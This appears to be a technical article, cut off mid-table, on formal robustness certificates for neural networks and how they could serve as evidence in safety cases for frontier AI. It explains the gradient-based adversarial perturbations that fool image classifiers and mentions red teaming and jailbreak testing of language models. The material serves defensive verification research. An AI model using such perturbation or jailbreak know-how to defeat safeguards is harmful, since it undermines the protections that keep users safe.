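# Formal robustness certificates as evidence in safety cases for frontier AI models

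## What a robustness certificate is and what a safety case asks for

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Researchers developed certificates after finding that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier misread it. Safety cases come from heavy industry, and the UK first introduced them formally for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Both are now relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety policies, and whether a proof would be the strongest evidence in such a case depends on exactly what it covers.

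### Adversarial inputs

An image classifier computes a score for each class from a picture's pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet classified the altered copy as a gibbon with high confidence, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Researchers call an input built this way adversarial.

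The error comes from the direction of the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the network's error, and changed it in that direction. This works because many small changes add up. For example, if a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 inputs, with weights of average size 0.01, and every input moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, although no single input has changed noticeably.

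Random steps of the same size mostly cancel one another, so they are weak evidence about the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training the same kind of network on images with random steps added lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%.

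### The certificate

Write $f_k(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $k$ on input $x$. The margin is the score of the wanted class $y$ minus that of its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

As long as the margin is positive, the answer stays the same. A certificate for an input $x_0$ is a proof that

$$\min_{x \in S} m(x) > 0$$

where $S$ is the perturbation set, usually all inputs within some distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the usual ways to measure that distance: the largest change to any one pixel, the straight-line distance, or the sum of all the changes. For the panda, a natural choice of $S$ is every picture in which no pixel has moved by more than 0.007. The gibbon copy lies in that set and has a negative margin, so no certificate for the set can exist.

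A robustness certificate for a two-class classifier with a linear score can be proved in one line. If the answer is the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, it cannot change when $x$ moves a straight-line distance of less than $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses this formula as its example of an exact certificate. If $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the score is 20 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the certified radius is 4. Moving $x$ four units straight towards the boundary brings the score to exactly zero.

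Deep networks have no formula this simple, so a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, computes a lower bound on the minimum margin. If that bound is positive, the certificate holds. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses "certificate" to mean a lower bound on the robustness radius, the distance within which the prediction cannot change, so the true radius may be much larger than the certified one.

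The perturbation set and the output property together make up a specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, calls them the pre-condition and the post-condition. The property can concern a class label or something else, such as a limit on a controller's output.

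Testing, by contrast, runs the network on chosen inputs. A single failure refutes the specification, but finding no failure establishes very little, because $S$ holds far too many inputs to try. A small colour image with 3,072 values has more than $10^{1465}$ variants if each value can stay the same or move one step up or down. Li and colleagues describe attacks as over-estimating a network's robustness and verifiers as under-estimating it, with the true robustness somewhere between.

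### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. The tool PyRAT is sound because its computed output ranges always contain the true outputs, according to its developers' entry in the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The developers say it is also complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero.

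Complete verification is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues point out, so the running time of every known method can increase steeply as networks grow. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per question, ran out of time on 2,994 of one set of 60,000 questions about image classifiers. Many verifiers therefore stop at a lower bound on the minimum margin that is quick to compute. If the true minimum is 0.4 and the quick method shows only that it is above −0.3, the property holds but the bound is too loose to prove it.

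That leaves three possible verdicts: proved, refuted (with a counterexample) and unknown. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of 3,373 specifications and refuted 1,182, which left 209 without a correct verdict. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple proved 544. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, and stops if that fails. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so its incompleteness may not explain the whole gap.

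An outsider can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A verdict of "proved" is harder to check because it depends on the verifier's code, which can have bugs even if the method it implements is sound. The organisers would eventually like to require proofs that another program can check. For now they rely partly on penalties, awarding ten points for a correct verdict and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the highest count, 955, belonged to a newcomer with a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

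Some certificates are probabilistic. The procedure makes its own random draws, and a proof bounds the probability that those draws lead it to certify a false statement, for instance at 0.1%. The bound holds for any input, including one chosen by an attacker, so it is a much stronger guarantee than sampling inputs and seeing no failure. Another 2026 entrant, SobolBox, is a sophisticated form of testing. It estimates output ranges from samples and optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

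### Language models

Current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, each layer in two steps. In the attention step, the model compares each token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to mix in information from the other positions. In the feedforward step, it multiplies each vector separately by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores into probabilities for the next token. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

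Unlike a pixel value, a word can't be shifted by 0.007, so a perturbation set for text needs a different construction. It can be a finite list of edits or a set of embedding-space perturbations, which are small continuous changes to the vectors that represent the tokens or a whole sentence. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses embedding-space perturbations. One of its two datasets covers users asking a chatbot whether it is human. Each relevant sentence has a set of variants with the same meaning. A separate language model turns these variants into vectors, and the perturbation set is the smallest box around those vectors in 30 dimensions. The specification requires a classifier to give the same, correct class to every point in the box. The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the proof covers only this network, not the language model.

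### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence supports each claim. The evidence consists of observable facts and results, including tests, expert judgements and formal proofs. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds: which version of the model is covered, who has access, which safeguards are running and how long the case remains valid. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

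Formal proof is on that list mostly as a future possibility. Buhl and colleagues call the field nascent. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form.

Developers now mainly use several kinds of testing. Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do dangerous things. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. Safeguard tests check whether refusals and filters hold up. The results appear in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological, chemical, cyber and AI-research capabilities, and states that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards.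 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests over one or several turns of conversation, and outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, combines capability evaluations with threat modelling and a section on safeguards.

Feakins and colleagues object to safety arguments that rely on this kind of evidence alone. They think the frontier AI literature tends to present a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at deployment. They counter that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are one step among many.

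### What a clean test record is worth

How much "we found no failures" means depends on the number of trials, and the dependence is easy to calculate. Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

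Zero failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. The Clopper–Pearson bound generalizes this to records that include failures. For example, one failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Suppose a model answers a billion requests a year and each has the same small, independent chance of causing the catastrophe. To meet the objective of one in ten million per year, the chance per request has to stay below about $10^{-16}$. Showing that by testing alone would take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ trials without a failure, which is more than any developer can run. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from other parts of the argument.

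The bound also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in deployment, an assumption attackers deliberately break. Someone could add random noise of size 0.007 to the panda image thousands of times, and the model might never classify it as a gibbon. The resulting bound would be correct for random noise but wouldn't cover an attacker who uses the model's gradient to choose the perturbation. A certificate avoids this problem within its perturbation set because it covers whichever perturbation in the set the attacker picks.

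Whether that advantage carries over to a safety case for a frontier model depends on three linked questions. The first is whether anyone can prove the property for a network of that size. The competition's benchmark for image transformers uses networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while the system in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case has a trillion. The second is whether the property that can be proved is the one that matters, since the specification concerns scores on a set of similar inputs and the objective is about deaths. The third is how much the proof should raise a reviewer's confidence that the system meets its objective.

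## How bounds are pushed through a network

To prove a certificate, a verifier needs a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input in the perturbation set. To get this bound, most verifiers start from the allowed range of each input and compute, layer by layer, which values the later units can take. The methods differ mainly in how much information about the inputs they carry from layer to layer, and carrying more gives a tighter bound but takes longer.

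A network with two inputs is enough to show all of them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \quad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The smallest possible margin is 0.5. If both units are positive, $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$, which is at most 2, and if only one is positive, it is also at most 2. So the network is robust on the whole square, and a method that fails to prove this does so because its bound is too loose.

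### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest value for every unit. Suppose a layer computes $z = Wx + b$ and each input $x_j$ lies within $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. Then

$$Wc + b - |W|r \;\le\; z \;\le\; Wc + b + |W|r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every entry made positive. ReLU never decreases, so it turns a range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

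In the example, both centres are 0 and both radii are 1, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ each lie in $[-2, 2]$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0, 2]$. The margin is therefore at least $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not certify robustness.

The bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on $x_2$. In a deep network this happens again at every layer, and the intervals can quickly become too wide to be useful.

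### Linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit by two straight lines instead of two numbers. A ReLU is called unstable if its input range $[l, u]$ includes both negative and positive values. For such a unit,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

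The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. A ReLU whose input range doesn't cross zero is linear on that range (it equals either $z$ or 0), so it needs no approximation.

CROWN then works backwards from the output:

1. Find $l$ and $u$ for every unit, either with intervals or by applying this same procedure to the unit's input.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Replace each unit that has a negative weight by its upper line, and each unit that has a positive weight by its lower line.
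3. Substitute the formula for $z$, which gives a weighted sum of the layer before. Repeat until only the inputs are left.
4. The margin is now at least $a \cdot x + c$ for some known $a$ and $c$. If every input can move by up to $\epsilon$ from $x_0$, the minimum of that expression is $a \cdot x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j|$.

In the example $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper line is $0.5z + 1$, and

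$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - (0.5z_1 + 1) - (0.5z_2 + 1) \;=\; 0.5 - 0.5(z_1 + z_2) \;=\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5$$

This is better than −1.5 because $x_2$ cancels out, which could not happen with intervals. It still isn't enough for a proof.

Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, by choosing different lines to bound them. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the upper and lower lines the same slope, and dropping that restriction raised the certified radius by up to 26%. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, is very similar and also keeps one lower and one upper line per unit.

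### Optimised slopes

Every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can use whichever is most useful. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu and colleagues adjusted the slopes by gradient ascent, the same technique used to train networks, to raise the proved bound. Their method is called α-CROWN. The search can stop at any point and the proof will still hold, because a badly chosen slope only makes the bound looser.

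Optimised slopes don't help with the running example. Both units enter the margin with a negative weight, so only their upper lines matter, and the bound stays at −0.5. They do help with a slightly different margin, $m' = 0.5 + h_1 - 0.5z_1$, in which $z_1$ also reaches the output through a shortcut around the ReLU, as in the residual networks common in image recognition. Replacing $h_1$ by its lower line gives

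$$m' \;\ge\; 0.5 + (\alpha - 0.5)z_1 \;\ge\; 0.5 - 2|\alpha - 0.5|$$

A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.5. Gradient ascent moves the slope to 0.5, where the bound is 0.5 and the certificate holds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

One could try a better approximation of each ReLU in the running example. For a single unstable unit, the tightest convex approximation is the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its three sides are given by $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and the upper line. A linear program, an optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear, can impose all three constraints on every unit at once.

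The answer is still −0.5. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1, so the true values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are also 1. But the triangle allows each to be as high as 1.5, which gives $2.5 - 1.5 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Any method that approximates each unit separately with a convex region has to allow this point.

Salman and colleagues described this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They solved the best relaxation of this kind for classifiers of digits and small colour images, and found that it closed little of the gap between what verifiers that use less computation could prove and what attacks could achieve. So poor choices of line were not the main cause of the shortfall.

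One way past the barrier is to constrain several units together. In the example, the joint constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ is true and gives the exact margin immediately, but a large network has an enormous number of groups of units, and most joint constraints are useless. The other way is to divide the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound picks an unstable unit and treats its negative and positive input ranges as separate cases, in each of which the unit is exactly linear. If the quickly computed bound is positive for a case, that case is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits another unit.

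Splitting the example on the sign of $z_1$ first goes as follows.

- If $z_1 < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $m \ge 2.5 - (0.5z_2 + 1) \ge 0.5$. This case is proved.
- If $z_1 \ge 0$, then $h_1 = z_1$ and $m \ge 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 \ge -0.5$. The verifier has to split again, on $z_2$.
  - If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $m = 2.5 - 2x_1 \ge 0.5$.
  - If $z_2 < 0$, then $m = 2.5 - z_1 \ge 0.5$.

All three final cases have a lower bound of 0.5, so the certificate holds, and the bound is exact.

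Splitting on $n$ unstable units can produce up to $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Verifiers therefore try to split first on the units that will raise the bound most, which may let them finish long before they have split every unit.

Splitting also creates a problem for plain bound propagation, which ignores the conditions that define each case. For example, the margin $0.5 + h_1 + h_2$ can never fall below 0.5. When $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both at least zero, it equals $0.5 + 2x_1$. Plain bound propagation minimises this over the whole square and gets −1.5, at $x_1 = -1$. But $z_1 + z_2 = -2$ there, so that point is outside the case. A linear program can enforce $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$, but linear programs are slow and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors.

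Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to put these conditions into the bound itself. For a quantity $g$ and a case with $z \ge 0$,

$$\min_{x \in S,\; z(x) \ge 0} g(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in S}\; \big[\, g(x) - \beta z(x) \,\big]$$

The inequality holds because subtracting $\beta z$ can only lower the value where $z$ is not negative. Outside the case, where $z < 0$, subtracting $\beta z$ raises the value, which keeps irrelevant points from lowering the minimum. Setting $\beta = 1$ for both units in the example gives $0.5 + z_1 + z_2 - z_1 - z_2 = 0.5$, as expected.

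As with the slopes, every permitted $\beta$ gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent searches for a $\beta$ that gives a tight one. If the conditions in a case contradict each other, the bound can grow without limit, and the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues report that the method runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs. If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the cases still open is a valid lower bound. Combined with optimised slopes, this method became α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition.

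### Exact methods and their cost

Before fast bound propagation, researchers mostly verified networks with general-purpose solvers. Reluplex and Planet turn the network and the negated property into logical and linear constraints, and a satisfiability solver searches for values that meet all of them. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property holds.

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

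$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1 - a)$$

With $a = 0$ the constraints force $h = 0$, and with $a = 1$ they force $h = z$. Letting $a$ take fractional values gives exactly the triangle above, so all of the extra precision comes from requiring $a$ to be a whole number. Given enough time, the solver finds the exact minimum margin for any network of this kind, which is 0.5 in the example.

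Exact verification methods can be very slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation for a single input to a network with 300 neurons. Current verifiers use parts of these methods. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, takes its search procedure from satisfiability solvers.

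There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, shows why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It translates logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some assignment of true (1) and false (0) satisfies all of them. For that clause, a single unit is enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

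Each clause's unit equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs can be fractions, so a second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all inputs $x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the second output is zero only if no input is a fraction.

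The verifier's task is to prove that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0. Such a proof exists exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly determine whether a solution exists for every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

This applies to the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, some with 100 variables. Faster hardware and better heuristics can keep extending the range of networks that verifiers handle, but a complete method that is fast on all networks is unlikely.

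### Training for provability

Another approach is to change the network so that cheap bounds suffice. Ordinary training minimises a loss computed from the network's scores. Certified training computes at least part of the loss from guaranteed bounds on those scores, so that the training process rewards networks for being easy to verify as well as for being right. A common form is a weighted average,

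$$L = (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{interval}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on adversarial images and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the loss when the scores take their worst values within the interval bounds.

If training shrinks the two output weights in the running example from 1 to 0.6, the margin becomes $2.5 - 0.6h_1 - 0.6h_2$, and even plain intervals give a lower bound of $2.5 - 2.4 = 0.1$ without splitting. But the output also reacts less to every change in the input, including changes that should produce a different answer.

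Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers built with state-of-the-art certified training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200. The perturbation size is a fraction of the full pixel range, so 2/255 means two steps in an 8-bit pixel value. α,β-CROWN tried to certify 10,000 test images for each network, which accounts for the 60,000 questions mentioned earlier.

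| Images and perturbation size | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

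Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right. Protecting against changes of eight steps, which are still small, therefore lowers accuracy by over 30 percentage points, and the proof covers only about a third of the images. I would not expect a developer to accept a loss that large in a general-purpose product.

Because some proofs timed out, the table also doesn't show whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust at 2/255. The wide network's figure is 60.3% and the standard one's is 66.0%, but the wide network's true figure could be as high as 74.6% if all its unfinished proofs turned out to be possible.

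### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. Entrants get the networks and specifications in standard file formats, and their tools run on rented machines of equal cost. Each question has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. The best tool on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so each benchmark counts equally, however many questions it has. Entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track, and the rest form an extended track.

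The benchmarks include image classification, aircraft collision avoidance, power-grid control, database indexing, malware detection and predicting when an aircraft part will wear out. Some involve checking properties other than robustness, for instance that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The networks range in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet-16.

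In 2025, seven tools completed the competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4, according to Kaulen and colleagues. It proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082. The organisers published a second ranking because rounding errors made some counterexamples work on one machine and fail on another.

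The July 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks, so its totals aren't directly comparable. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. A newcomer called vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it combines most of the techniques described above. It settled 3,108 questions, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no answers marked incorrect. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6.

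The winner's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks show where the difficulty lies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
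| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many units are unstable over the perturbation set, and how loose the bounds on the network's operations are, than on its parameter count. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16 but left 77 of 200 unresolved for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties cover changes to only a single pixel.

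The percentages also depend on the choice of questions. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that basic CROWN could already certify, so a verifier could likely certify a larger share of all images than the table suggests. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60 questions in another benchmark, which covers the six certified-training networks and deliberately includes questions that had timed out before. On safeNLP the verifier answered every question, but in 662 of the 1,080 boxes around sentence variants it found a point that the classifier gets wrong.

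On the transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, took first place by returning "proved" for all 200 questions, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may have a much better way of bounding transformers, or some of its verdicts may be wrong. The scoring can't show which, because the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the questions for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the regular track, ten of ACT's answers were marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, so its transformer result is weak evidence that verifiers can reliably handle even these very small transformers.

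## How attention is bounded

Even very small transformers are hard to verify, because they contain operations that plain ReLU networks lack, and linear bounds fit those operations poorly.

Most of the trouble comes from the attention step, which each layer runs in several parallel copies called heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $i$ it then computes

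$$s_j = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The score $s_j$ measures how well the query matches key $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into the attention weights $a_j$.

An attention score is harder to bound than a feedforward layer because the query and the key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to multiply two uncertain numbers rather than an uncertain number and a fixed weight. Splitting also helps less. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so splitting its input range there removes the error, but a product of two variables stays curved however finely the verifier divides their ranges. Branch and bound can therefore reduce the error but not eliminate it.

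Because of the softmax, raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight. If a verifier computes a range for each weight separately, those ranges therefore allow combinations of weights that no input can produce.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from every entry and divides by the standard deviation. The divisor changes with the input. For example, the vector $(t, -t)$, with $t$ between 2 and 4, has mean 0 and standard deviation $t$, so the normalised vector is always $(1, -1)$. A verifier that bounds the first entry and the divisor separately treats them as independent numbers between 2 and 4, so it gets a range from 0.5 to 2 for the normalised first entry.

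### Planes for the query–key products

Shi and colleagues published the first verification method for transformers in 2020, according to Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. It extends linear bound propagation to every operation in the network. For a product $qk$ with $q$ in $[q_L, q_U]$ and $k$ in $[k_L, k_U]$, the lower bound is a plane. It follows from the fact that $(q - q_L)(k - k_L)$ can't be negative:

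$$qk \;\ge\; k_L\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_L$$

The inequality $(q_U - q)(k_U - k) \ge 0$ gives a second, equally valid plane. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the two planes are $P_1 = -q - k - 1$ and $P_2 = q + k - 1$. At $q = k = 1$, the product is 1, so $P_2$ is exact, while $P_1$ gives −3. At $q = k = -1$, the product is also 1, but $P_1$ is exact and $P_2$ gives −3. Shi and colleagues always used $P_1$.

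A year later, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert and colleagues represented each quantity as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms. Quantities that share a noise term vary together, so zonotopes keep some of the information that intervals lose. The method certified radii 28 times as large on average as the earlier state of the art, and it was the first to certify transformers on long texts in which an attacker may replace each word with any of its synonyms. Huang and colleagues describe it as faster than Shi's backward propagation but no better at verifying. The 28-fold gain was probably over a faster and looser variant of Shi's method.

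Both teams worked on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists no other earlier work on verifying transformers. Its method finds the exact worst case, but only for networks that replace the softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function.

Two teams improved the planes for products in 2026. At any given point the higher of $P_1$ and $P_2$ is the better lower bound, but the higher of two planes isn't a linear function, and keeping both at every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrote the maximum with a ReLU and then used the standard lower line for a ReLU:

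$$\max(P_1, P_2) \;=\; P_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(P_2 - P_1) \;\ge\; P_1 + \alpha\,(P_2 - P_1), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $(2\alpha - 1)(q + k) - 1$. This is $P_1$ when $\alpha = 0$, $P_2$ when $\alpha = 1$, and a flat plane at −1 when $\alpha = 0.5$. As in α-CROWN, gradient-based optimisation can search for the values of $\alpha$ that give the strongest certificate.

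Huang and colleagues independently used the same family of planes, along with a second family built from tangents to a curved bound. They explain that tuning helps because whether a proof succeeds depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest, and the best tilt for that input differs from one question to the next, even though every plane in the first family lies equally far below the product when averaged over the whole square. With tuned planes, they verified 85% of the robustness questions that existing methods had failed to verify.

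Liu and colleagues tested ten whole models, from the word vectors to the final label. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers and vectors of 312 entries. On each of 1,400 tasks, they looked for the certified radius, the largest change to a single word's vector that the verifier could prove harmless. Tuning made little difference with one layer, but it raised the certified radius over Shi's method by a factor of up to 3.6 with six layers and up to about 2.7 for TinyBERT. The tuned planes did worse on only one task.

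These gains require much longer searches, averaging 974 seconds instead of 11 for the six-layer model trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The proofs cover complete networks, but the networks only classify sentiment, and the attacker can change only one word's vector. The standard models also use a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation.

### An exact bound for the softmax

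Once a verifier has a range for every score, it computes the smallest possible value of $\sum_j c_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $c_j$ is a lower bound on what that token would contribute to the margin if it had all the attention. Earlier verifiers approximated the softmax first and applied the coefficients afterwards. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) handles the two together and finds the exact minimum over the score ranges.

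Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$, which lies between a known $L_j$ and $U_j$. The task is to minimise

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}$$

The $K$ tokens are numbered so that $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_K$. For each $m$ from 0 to $K$, $\tau_m$ is the value of the fraction when the first $m$ tokens take their highest scores ($y_j = U_j$) and the others take their lowest ($y_j = L_j$). By the threshold theorem, the minimum of the fraction is the smallest of the $K + 1$ candidates $\tau_0, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$.

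Suppose there are three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and each $y_j$ lies between 1 and 2:

| $m$ | $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | $\tau_m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
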